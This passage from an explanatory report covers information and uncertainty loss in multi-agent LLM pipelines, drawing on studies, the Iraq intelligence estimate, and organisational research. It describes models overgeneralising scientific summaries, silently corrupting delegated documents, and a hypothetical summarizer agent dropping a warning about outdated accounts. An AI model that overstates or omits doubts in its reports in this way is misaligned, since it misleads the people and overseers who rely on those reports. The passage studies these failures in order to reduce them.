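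Much of the loss also depended on wording that suited the task poorly. When the researchers rewrote the three-stage instructions without mathematical vocabulary such as "numerical quantities", the loss from sending a condensed list on MATH-500 shrank by 11.5 to 35.0 points for each of the seven models that had shown one. In a four-stage pipeline, the same change didn't help Gemma, whose loss rose from 35.5 points to 45.0. Builders therefore can't assume that sending a list will cause the same loss under different instructions.

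### Where to show the source again

If a builder can re-ground only one stage, an early one seems the best choice because every later stage depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline whose first handoff restated the problem in full and whose second condensed it. They re-grounded either the stage that wrote the condensed message or the stage that received it.

Re-grounding the receiver worked better than re-grounding the writer on all seven models and both sets of problems. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the receiver recovered 23.5 points of accuracy, compared with 25.0 for re-grounding every stage, while re-grounding the writer lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Re-grounding the writer lowered accuracy on MATH-500 for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points, and on GSM-Hard for three of the seven.

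The data-processing inequality helps explain why there was no gain. The writer already had a full restatement, and anything more it took from the original still had to pass through the same condensed message. The inequality doesn't explain why a second look at the problem would do harm. In the Norvale pipeline, the lesson would be to show the analyst the retrieval agent's original message as well as the summarizer's shortened version. A person who checks the final recommendation needs the source for the same reason.

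Bu and colleagues also tried to predict, from the instructions alone, which stage would lose accuracy. Their rule was that a stage would lose accuracy if it had to output only an arithmetic expression, and would make up for a condensed message if it could reason step by step. Before running two new pipelines, they fixed seven predictions and the conditions under which they would reject the rule. Four of the predictions could distinguish it from a simpler rule based only on the kind of message. Three of those failed, and the fourth gave no usable result.

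In one of the new pipelines, re-grounding Gemma 3 12B gained 9.0 points at the stage restricted to an expression and 46.0 at the stage that could reason. The other three models also gained more at the stage that could reason. As the inequality would suggest, freedom to reason evidently doesn't restore a missing condition. But the stage that could reason also solved the problem, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two roles. A builder who wants to know where a pipeline loses information has to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the result.

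Of the study's 118 main tests, 70 remained significant after a correction for multiple testing and 54 after a stricter one. These statistics deserve some caution because the researchers wrote down how to group the tests only after the experiments had ended, and because they withdrew the main predictions of their original plan, which concerned a different idea. The large differences that recur across models are stronger evidence than the number of significant tests.

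Re-grounding did not make splitting the task worthwhile either. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems in a single call but only 55.5% with its re-grounded pipeline. The four-stage re-grounded pipeline scored 12.0 points lower than a single call on average and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Where a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline, re-grounding typically closed 63% of the gap.

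Newer small models still lost accuracy. Gemma 4 12B fell from 86.5% in a single call to 45.0% in the strict pipeline, and re-grounding restored 37.0 points. None of the 21 models was a frontier model, and both main problem sets are mathematical. The loss was smaller on a simple task about the last letters of words, in all four comparisons the researchers could make across two models. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which a Claude model answered the parts of a question either in one context or in separate ones. Using separate contexts lowered its score by 3.8 points across four question-answering tasks. A business pipeline may well lose less accuracy than Gemma did on competition mathematics, but it can lose accuracy in the same way wherever a handoff omits something the task requires.

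### Passing the same text on many times

The pipelines in *The Decomposition Tax* pass a problem through three or four stages. Psychologists have studied much longer chains of people for decades. In the 1930s Frederic Bartlett described serial reproduction, a method in which one person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next person reads that version and does the same, and so on. The stories grew shorter, lost unfamiliar details and came to resemble stories the readers already knew.

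Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran similar chains with language models. In each round, a model translated an English text of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, with instructions to preserve all of its meaning. The main experiments lasted 100 rounds and used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on book summaries, film scripts and news articles.

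One news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. After two rounds, the slabs had only damaged the car, which was now worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. The number stayed the same in every round, but its currency, its meaning and the parties involved all changed, so a gate that compares only numbers would have missed most of these changes.

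Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured accuracy by judging how many claims in each version agreed with the original. When Llama translated news articles, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round went through both languages and the two models took turns at random, only about 6% of the claims still agreed after ten rounds. Rephrasing in English, which is closer to what a writing agent in a pipeline does, also reduced accuracy, and reduced it more when different models took turns.

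In one test, Mohamed and colleagues lowered Llama's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, to almost zero. Accuracy when translating through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, which is evidence against their claim that the degradation is inevitable. Perhaps the text had reached a form that further rounds of translation left unchanged. An agent pipeline is less likely to stabilize in this way, because each stage does a different job. It also has far fewer than a hundred stages, but some of them discard material on purpose, which the models in this test were instructed not to do.

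Later work found a similar problem in much stronger models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content, and the other models did worse. The damage came as occasional severe errors that nothing in the document flagged, rather than as a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction. Larger documents and irrelevant files made the corruption worse, and giving the models tools did not help.

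### Forms and files

Prescribing what a handoff must contain can reduce what is lost. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend that an agent delegating a task state the objective, the required output, the available tools and the boundaries. In their example, a subagent looks for the cause of an outdated schedule and must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, so the delegating agent receives the evidence along with the conclusion.

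A form of this kind preserves only what its designer thought to ask for, and no designer can anticipate every detail that will matter in an unusual case. The condensed lists in *The Decomposition Tax* were structured, but they did worse than prose because they had no place for relationships. In the Norvale case, a field for the financial year would have prevented the analyst's mistake. A field for unresolved doubts might also have preserved the retrieval agent's warning, though agents and people can lose a doubt in several other ways.

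Another way to limit the loss is to store the full material and pass on a pointer to it. In Anthropic's research system, a subagent can save its work in a file and return a short reference to the orchestrator, which avoids retelling the result or copying it into every later message. A later stage can then recover details that a summary dropped, which the data-processing inequality rules out when that stage has only the summary. The pointer helps only if a later stage follows it. An analyst that sees nothing odd in a profit of €4.2 million has little reason to open the accounts, so the builder may have to instruct it to open them.

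### One agent or several

For some tasks, the purpose of the handoff is to discard most of the text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes search as compression. In the system it describes, subagents return only their most important findings to a lead agent. In Anthropic's internal tests, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 with subagents on Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Short handoffs suit this task because the lead agent needs only a list of each company's directors, and no subagent depends on another's list.

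Much of the advantage came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain is therefore compatible with Tran and Kiela's results, which came from comparisons with equal reasoning budgets. Anthropic also warned that the design was a poor fit for work where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most programming.

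The system includes a form of re-grounding, a return to the sources after the handoffs that compressed them. Once the lead agent writes its report, a citation agent receives the report and the documents behind it and looks for the passage that supports each claim. The lead agent also saves its plan outside the context window, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens.

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, argued in 2025 against using several agents. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition co-founder Walden Yan compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone. In his example, one agent builds the background for a copy of the video game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. Neither can see the other's choices about style and movement, so the parts may not fit together. According to *Cognition / Devin*,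 a summary of Yan's essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents", the remedy is to share full traces, the complete records of what agents did, instead of single messages.

The two companies were describing different work. Lists of directors can be joined without conflict, but two parts of a program have to agree on many small decisions that nobody thinks to write in a handoff. By 2026 both had moved towards a middle position. In April, ten months after the essay, Cognition announced that a narrower class of multi-agent designs did work. In these designs, several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one line of work changes the code. A separate reviewer can then find faults without making choices that clash with the writer's. According to ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, Cognition's reviewer caught an average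 of two bugs in each proposed change, and 58% of them were severe. Communication between agents remained difficult.

Anthropic moved the other way, toward fewer subagents. Its *Agent Harness Design* reports that with Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, the ability to start subagents improved BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. That figure and the earlier 90.2% come from different tests, so they can't be used to measure how far the advantage has shrunk, but single agents were clearly more competitive by then. KIberblick reports that by October 2026, when Anthropic advised using fewer subagents, one unnamed customer had measured roughly double the speed with a single agent. KIberblick also describes companies in which each team tested its own subagent and nobody measured the final result. They could easily miss a loss like the one Bu and colleagues found, because every stage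 can follow its instructions while the pipeline as a whole fails.

### The cost of passing everything on

In *The Decomposition Tax*, the re-grounded pipelines used a median of 1.17 times as many tokens as the strict ones. The increase was small largely because a mathematical problem is only a few lines long, and it would be larger for a long source such as a company's accounts. Suppose the source is 100,000 tokens long and each of five stages writes 2,000 tokens. If every stage after the first reads only its predecessor's message, the pipeline reads 108,000 tokens. If every stage reads the source and all earlier messages, it reads 520,000, nearly five times as many. Showing the source again to just one well-chosen stage of the first pipeline raises its total to 208,000.

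Multi-agent systems use many more tokens than a single agent, even when the agents don't share everything. Anthropic found in 2025 that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports a later estimate from the company of 3 to 10 times. Pooling everything in one agent avoids repeated reading of the same material but fills that agent's context window.

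A full history can also do harm through the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. Re-grounding a stage in the original source avoids this, because the source contains none of the previous agents' failed attempts. But it also leaves out what those agents learned, such as the retrieval agent's discovery that the register listed several filings for Norvale. An analyst that received the accounts but not that message would see the year 2022 on the first page and have to realise for itself that newer accounts might exist.

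## How uncertainty drops out of a report

The retrieval agent's doubt about the Norvale accounts disappeared at the first handoff, and none of the later messages showed any sign of it. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon called this kind of loss in human organisations *uncertainty absorption*. It happens when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The receiver then has little means of judging whether the inference is correct.

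### Why organisations absorb uncertainty

March and Simon did not treat absorption as a malfunction. Their book set out to "replace fancy with fact" about how people think and behave in organisations (quoted in Weick, 2019, *Evolving Reactions*), and one such fact is that people can attend to very little at once. A finance director can't read every supplier's accounts, so specialists who handle the evidence condense it into something others can act on. Absorption also helps departments to coordinate. If sales, production and purchasing each made their own forecast of next year's demand, their plans wouldn't fit together, so a company often adopts one forecast and treats it as a fact.

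This gives power to whoever draws the inference. Most information enters an organisation at one place, such as the desk of the clerk who inspects deliveries, and people elsewhere have no independent view of it. They base their decisions on the clerk's verdict, even if the clerk has no authority over those decisions. Some people use this influence deliberately, but it exists even when nobody intends to mislead. In the Norvale pipeline, the summarizer had no say over the contract, but it determined what the analyst, the writer and the final agent took as given.

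### Three judgments at 80%

Suppose the Norvale agents had put numbers on their judgments. The retrieval agent is 80% sure that the accounts are the latest, the analyst is 80% sure that Norvale's profits are in lasting decline, and the writer is 80% sure that the supply of housings is at risk. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. The writer's message, however, states flatly that supply is at risk. Adding "80% sure" to it would still mislead the final agent, because that number covers only the writer's own step.

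Judgments in a pipeline are rarely independent, and how this affects the combined probability depends on what each 80% means. An analyst that assumes the accounts are current is estimating how likely a lasting decline is if they are. The writer is estimating how likely a supply problem is if the decline is real. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these is correct whether or not the judgments are related, so the answer is still 51%.

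If each 80% is instead the overall probability of that claim, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending, as with failures at different stages, on how much the errors overlap. Someone who receives three scores of 80% can't tell which calculation to use.

The conclusion might also be true for a different reason. A strike could threaten Norvale's deliveries even if its profits were rising. If the chance of a supply problem is 20% when either of the first two judgments is wrong, the total chance of a problem is 0.512 + 0.36 × 0.2, or about 58%, still well below the 80% the writer would have reported.

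### Layers of judgment about Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programs. The agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear program.

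The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that most of the main conclusions in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. One of the faults was "layering", which the committee defined as building an assessment mainly on previous judgments, without substantial new intelligence. The committee considered layering legitimate and often useful, provided that analysts carry the accumulated uncertainty forward, but found that in several important cases they had not done so.

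The committee traced one such chain through the assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons:

1. Analysts regarded the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely from this, they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely from that, they judged that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year.

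*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) explains that such trucks could be used to decontaminate an area where people were moving chemical weapons, but also to fight fires. If this truck was there in case of fire, little remained to support the later judgments.

The analysts did hedge their estimate of the stockpile, writing that Iraq "probably" had at least 100 tons and "possibly" as much as 500, and they admitted they had little specific information. But readers couldn't see that the estimate depended on the truck, so they couldn't tell how weak that "probably" was. Similarly, the claim that Iraq's biological weapons program was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War rested mainly on reports of mobile production units, and most of those reports came from one informant whom US intelligence officers could not question directly.

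### From the estimate to the public paper

More doubts disappeared as officials shortened the estimate. A summary of "key judgments" at the front stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the sentence should have included one of the caveats from the main text. A State Department analyst pointed out that many readers don't get beyond the key judgments.

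Three days after the agencies finished the classified estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper with its own version of the key judgments. The table compares five of those judgments.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the same four |
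| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500, despite "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Drone aircraft | Probably for delivering biological weapons; a footnote records the Air Force's disagreement | Probably for delivering biological weapons, in the view of "most analysts"; no footnote |
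| Biological attack | Possible by bomb, missile, aerial sprayer or covert operative | The same, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The white paper adds a "probably" to the classified sentence on chemical production, but the word applies to the list of agents, not to the claim that production had begun. Because of that added word, someone counting hedges would have found no loss in the sentence.

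The white paper also obscured a disagreement when it said that most specialists thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The four agencies that analyse intelligence from all sources were evenly split. The classified estimate reached "most agencies" by including two agencies that mainly collect intelligence. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, disagreed, but the white paper did not name it.

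The official in charge of drafting the white paper told the committee that he had advised his staff to avoid "we" for purely stylistic reasons. Nobody had yet decided whether the paper would name an author, so readers might not have known who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that the statements under it were assessments. But a similar paper from 1998 contained only one "we" and still conveyed doubt through phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests", so the drafters could have avoided the pronoun without removing the doubt.

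Style doesn't explain the missing footnote or the added reference to the US homeland. In the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide says that neither the director nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had inserted that reference. The committee's vice chairman found it significant that all the changes made Iraq seem more dangerous. The committee found no evidence that the administration had pressured analysts to change their judgments, although three Democratic members disagreed.

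Restoring the caveats would have made the estimate more honest, but it would still have been wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Some of the remaining caveats even made the threat look worse. The analysts warned that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's efforts, which suggested that the programs were larger than estimated, but they did not warn that the programs might be dormant.

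### Summaries that claim more than their sources

A language model can overstate a claim in a single summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. A summary counted as broader than its source if it turned a result about particular participants into a statement about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

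One abstract, for instance, reported that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

The table below gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. The researchers first asked the models for a plain summary, then in a separate test told them not to introduce any inaccuracies.

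| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the models that summarized abstracts, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Those odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

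Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

A change of tense is often harmless, so some of these cases matter little. The study also measured how broad a claim is, which is different from how certain it sounds. The broader claims often still contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so a check that looks only for missing hedges would pass many of them. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and the models differed so much that later ones may behave differently.

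*Organizations* was about people who draw inferences, but a summarizer can absorb uncertainty just by choosing shorter words. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. The size of the effect depended on the design of the compressed text. The study did not involve handoffs between agents, but if they behave similarly, a formal hedge such as "filing date unconfirmed" may survive a summary better than a conversational one.

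### Passing confidence from one agent to another

A builder could require every agent to attach a confidence score to its message. The scores are *calibrated* if claims marked 80% turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Language models are often poorly calibrated. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research in which training on human ratings made models more helpful but also made them express unwarranted confidence. They suggest that raters may rate hedged answers lower.

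Even a well-calibrated score leaves out the alternatives that an agent considered. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that chooses among three search queries. In one case it assigns them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends only the first query both times, so the next agent can't tell a clear choice from a near tie. They use the term "confidence laundering" for when later agents trust an uncertain decision because it arrives in a clean, usable form.

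A score of 36% would show that the choice was doubtful, but not what else to try. Suppose a new document supports the second query three times as strongly as the others. An agent that has all three probabilities can triple the second and rescale them to add up to 100%, which raises the second query to 61% and lowers the first to 21%. An agent that has only the first query and its score can't make this correction.

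The researchers tested how much doubt different handoffs preserve, using Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on questions that required web searches. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers classed it as uncertain when its answers varied widely in meaning. They then measured how well a downstream program could detect this uncertainty from the handoff. A score or a written description conveyed some of the uncertainty that the answer alone left out. A signal taken from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, worked best.

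In a separate comparison of several models, adding an uncertainty signal to the handoff made every downstream model less overconfident. These results are encouraging, but noticing doubt is only useful if the next agent responds sensibly. People also can't read activations, and developers who use a model through a company's online service can't access them.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, shows that stated confidence can also do harm. It tests AUQ, a method in which an agent keeps its stated confidence and an explanation in memory for later steps. The paper uses AUROC to measure how well the resulting scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

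On a set of yes-or-no questions, AUQ reached 0.70 with Qwen3-8B but only 0.42 with Mistral-7B. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Qwen's accuracy from 75% to 85% but lowered Mistral's from 67% to 63%, so an agent relying on Mistral's answers would have done better to ignore the scores. The pattern was the same on a second set of questions. Both models are small, and the researchers were comparing AUQ with their own method, so another team might get better results from it. A builder should still check that an agent's scores are informative before letting another agent rely on them.

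The researchers' own method, LProp, passes on candidate answers, each with a weight and some internal information. A trained program then adjusts the weights as new evidence arrives, much as in the search-query example. LProp reached 0.80 with Qwen and 0.77 with Mistral on the yes-or-no questions, and gave more correct answers than the four methods they compared it with. But it is harder to adopt than a written score because it requires separate training and access to the model's internal workings.

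### Keeping a report usable

One could object that a report with every caveat would be unusable. If each of five stages adds four caveats, the last reader gets twenty, with no indication of which matter. March and Simon's argument that people must condense what they know applies to doubts as much as to facts.

The Iraq estimate is partly an example of this problem. John McLaughlin, then acting Director of Central Intelligence, said in remarks reported by PBS in 2004 that publishing the key judgments without sufficient caveats was a significant error. He added that the full text covered the doubts and dissents much more thoroughly, but apparently not all readers had reviewed it. Kerr quotes him as saying that anyone who read it from cover to cover would find "ample material for serious debate". So the agencies had written down many of their doubts, but where busy readers were unlikely to see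 them.

Numerical probabilities take up little space, and later stages can combine them. They are also more precise than "probably", which one reader may take to mean 55% and another 90%. But a probability is itself an inference. An agent that receives "80%" without the evidence can't judge whether 80% is right, so the number can hide uncertainty as well as express it. A number can also survive after the information about what it qualifies is lost, which *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls "structural flattening". Something similar happened to the "probably" in the white paper.

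Another approach is to record each claim's provenance: where it came from and which earlier judgments it depends on. This record would have shown readers that the 500-ton figure depended on a truck, and that several statements about biological weapons depended on one informant. A program can attach a document's date and location without asking a model how sure it is. However, provenance doesn't measure how strong the evidence is, and it helps only if the reader checks the source.

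The most efficient approach is to flag only the doubts that could change the decision. Suppose that changing supplier would cost €100,000 and prevent any interruption, while an interruption would cost €150,000. Changing is worthwhile if the chance of an interruption is above two thirds. Doubts that lower the estimated chance from 80% to 58% would reverse the decision, so they are worth flagging. If an interruption would cost €1 million, changing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%, and the same doubts would not affect the decision.

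To apply this rule, an upstream agent has to know what the decision is, how bad each outcome would be, and what doubts the agents before it had. With a threshold of two thirds, each of the three Norvale agents could reason that 80% was high enough and leave its doubt out, even though their doubts together would reverse the decision. Flagging therefore works best when each handoff also includes a running estimate of confidence in the whole chain, which requires reasonably reliable numbers.

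If nobody has tested an agent's confidence scores, it seems safer to start by having the agent give its sources and briefly flag any doubt that might overturn the result. The Norvale summarizer could have linked to the filing and written "Operating profit was €4.2 million in 2022, but newer accounts may exist", which is still a single sentence.

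## Why people filter what they report upward, and whether agents do the same

The Norvale summarizer had room in its single sentence for the retrieval agent's warning but left it out. An employee who did this might have been overloaded and misjudged which details the analyst would need, or might have expected a manager to react badly to doubtful accounts. A longer report or a better form would help an overloaded employee, who would gladly share the information, but an employee who feared the manager's reaction would probably fill the extra space with something else.

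Research on organisations offers evidence about both problems, but that evidence comes from people, who have colleagues, superiors and careers. Whether it applies to agents depends on why people hold information back.

### What repeated filtering does to a report

The economist Anthony Downs calculated how quickly information can disappear on its way up a hierarchy. Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, supposed that each official passes on half of what arrives. After six handoffs, the person at the top receives

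(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

or about 1.6% of the original information.

People may pass on more than half of what they know. In experiments by Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts in 1974, participants who played managers in a personnel department passed on about 73% of their information, according to *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*. At that rate, about 15% would survive six handoffs. The article also says that a project worker's immediate supervisor can be expected to receive 55% to 75% of the information about a problem, which does no harm if the supervisor doesn't need the rest. If six officials in a row each discarded only the less important half of what they received, the information that reached the top would be the most important 1.6%.

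A preference for good news changes the mix of reports that reach the top as well as their number. Suppose that half of the original reports are favourable, and that each level passes on 60% of the favourable reports it receives and 40% of the unfavourable ones. The first level passes on half of all its reports, so counting them would not reveal the bias. But after six handoffs, 4.7% of the favourable reports survive and only 0.4% of the unfavourable ones, so 92% of the reports that reach the top are favourable. With an unbiased filter, the top would still receive equal numbers of each.

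Downs (1964) predicted this kind of result in an earlier paper, *A Theory of Bureaucracy*. He argued that distortions often accumulate from level to level and leave top officials with an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. He attributed this to self-interest. Some officials, "climbers", want power, income and prestige, while others, "conservers", want to keep what they have, and both depend on their superiors for promotion. Downs offered these ideas as hypotheses, without measurements to support them.

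### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran one of the first experiments on this reluctance in 1970. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the design. While each of 36 participants worked on a task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was absent, should call home about some good or bad news. The other participant, really an actor, arrived soon afterwards. All but one of the real participants mentioned the message, but while 82% of those with good news also revealed that it was good, only 26% of those with bad news revealed that it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

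Tesser, Rosen and Conlee found in 1972 that people were more reluctant to share bad news with the person it affected than with someone else. A participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting a call with news. If that actor returned to the room after the call, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the other actor returned, 85% explained that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad.

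People who withhold bad news may be trying to spare the recipient. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine accidentally seeing a close friend's exam result and then being asked about it by the friend. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance to tell averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much more strongly than fear of blame, with standardized coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12. Fear of making a bad impression had no clear effect. The situation was imaginary, though, and an employee may worry more about a superior's opinion than about a friend's.

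None of these experiments made reporting part of anyone's job. Head and colleagues gave 35 students the role of middle manager and told them to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to choose impersonal methods. The researchers suggest that people may behave differently when they have a managerial role and explicit instructions to report. However, the news in this experiment travelled down the hierarchy, and the researchers measured only how the students delivered it.

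### Reporting to someone with power or opinions

In O'Reilly and Roberts's three experiments, participants played members of an organisation and decided what to send to a superior, a subordinate or a colleague at their own level. The researchers also varied how much the sender trusted the receiver and how much influence the receiver had. Participants passed favourable information upward more readily than unfavourable information, and they held back more from receivers they distrusted. The receiver's influence had a less consistent effect than direction or trust.

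A listener's opinions can also affect a report, even if the listener has no power. In *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain* (Manis, Cornell and Moore, 1974), 96 students who favoured legalizing marijuana heard a neutral talk on the subject. Each student then summarized the talk for a partner, who had expressed support for legalization or opposition to it in a recording. Judges who heard only the summaries thought the original speaker was more favourable to legalization when the student had been addressing a supporter.

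The difference grew as the delay between the talk and the summary increased from zero to about 12 minutes, perhaps because the students remembered the talk less clearly. But the researchers counted the arguments for and against legalization and found no difference between the two groups of summaries. The bias was evidently in the wording or emphasis, so a gate that checked only whether each argument was present would have missed it.

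Manis and colleagues also found a possible reward for this bias. In a second experiment, listeners rated speakers more favourably for relaying information that supported the listeners' own views, even though it was clear that the speakers didn't necessarily agree with it. A messenger can therefore gain or lose approval for a message someone else chose.

### What happens when a chain has more layers

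Economists have a reason to expect the opposite of what Downs feared. In 1986 Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways for an organisation to screen projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every manager in a series approves it. In a *polyarchy*, several managers decide independently, and any one of them can approve it. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, also considers committees, in which every member evaluates the project and a set number must approve it.

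Suppose that two managers each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A hierarchy, in which both must approve a project, accepts 64% of good projects (0.8²) and 9% of bad ones (0.3²). A polyarchy, in which either manager's approval is enough, accepts 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones. The hierarchy accepts far fewer bad projects, but it also rejects 36% of the good ones.

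A sensible junior manager who knows that a superior will check again would send up some doubtful projects. If the junior manager sends up 95% of good projects and 50% of bad ones while the superior stays as strict as before, the hierarchy approves 76% of good projects and 15% of bad ones. This is an improvement if good and bad projects are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Sah and Stiglitz therefore predicted that managers would send up more projects when more superiors would recheck their decisions.

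Psychologists predicted that employees would pass less information up the hierarchy. One reason is *evaluation apprehension*, the fear of a bad assessment. Another is *lack of control*, the sense that speaking up will make no difference, which can lead employees to stop caring about the organisation's goals. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) found little direct evidence for or against this prediction. One of the more relevant studies surveyed 40 employees, who cited the hierarchy as a reason for silence in 20% of cases.

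### A test in one company and a laboratory

Reitzig and Maciejovsky first studied a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees in 66 countries. In 2006 the company invited employees to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. Middle managers assessed whether each idea was useful locally, potentially useful to the whole business, both or neither. Their superiors reviewed only the ideas that the managers thought might suit the whole business. The main analysis covered 9,765 assessments and controlled for factors such as the type of idea, the length of its description, and the manager's age and experience.

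Managers in more hierarchical business units passed fewer ideas upward. The researchers estimate that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number of ideas passed up by roughly 10%. Hierarchy had no clear effect on decisions about whether an idea was useful locally, which managers made with colleagues at their own level, so they weren't simply judging every idea more harshly.

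However, the company had only three main business units, and the researchers measured hierarchy for each unit as a whole, so the comparison involves just three organisational structures despite the large number of ideas. Reitzig and Maciejovsky controlled for the size of each unit, but some other difference between the three could still explain the result.

To separate the possible causes, they simulated a middle manager with one or two superiors and calculated when the manager would profit by passing on more ideas and when by passing on fewer. They then used the same rules in an experiment with 60 students. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, five of them good, with only a rough indication of each one's quality. The student could pay 30 units of experimental money to learn an idea's exact quality. The budget of 180 units was enough to check six ideas, and the student kept whatever was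 left over.

The student then chose which ideas to send to a simulated superior, who could fully check only two. In some rounds, a second superior reviewed what the first had passed on. Everyone shared in the organisation's profit, which fell if it adopted a bad idea or missed a good one. After 20 rounds, the researchers kept these rules for one group of students and added a cost for each of the other two groups.

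| Condition | Added cost to the student | Average ideas passed on, out of ten | Estimated change with a second superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared profit only | None | 5.68 | +0.1 |
| Fear of criticism | 400 units for passing on a bad idea | 5.43 | −0.1 |
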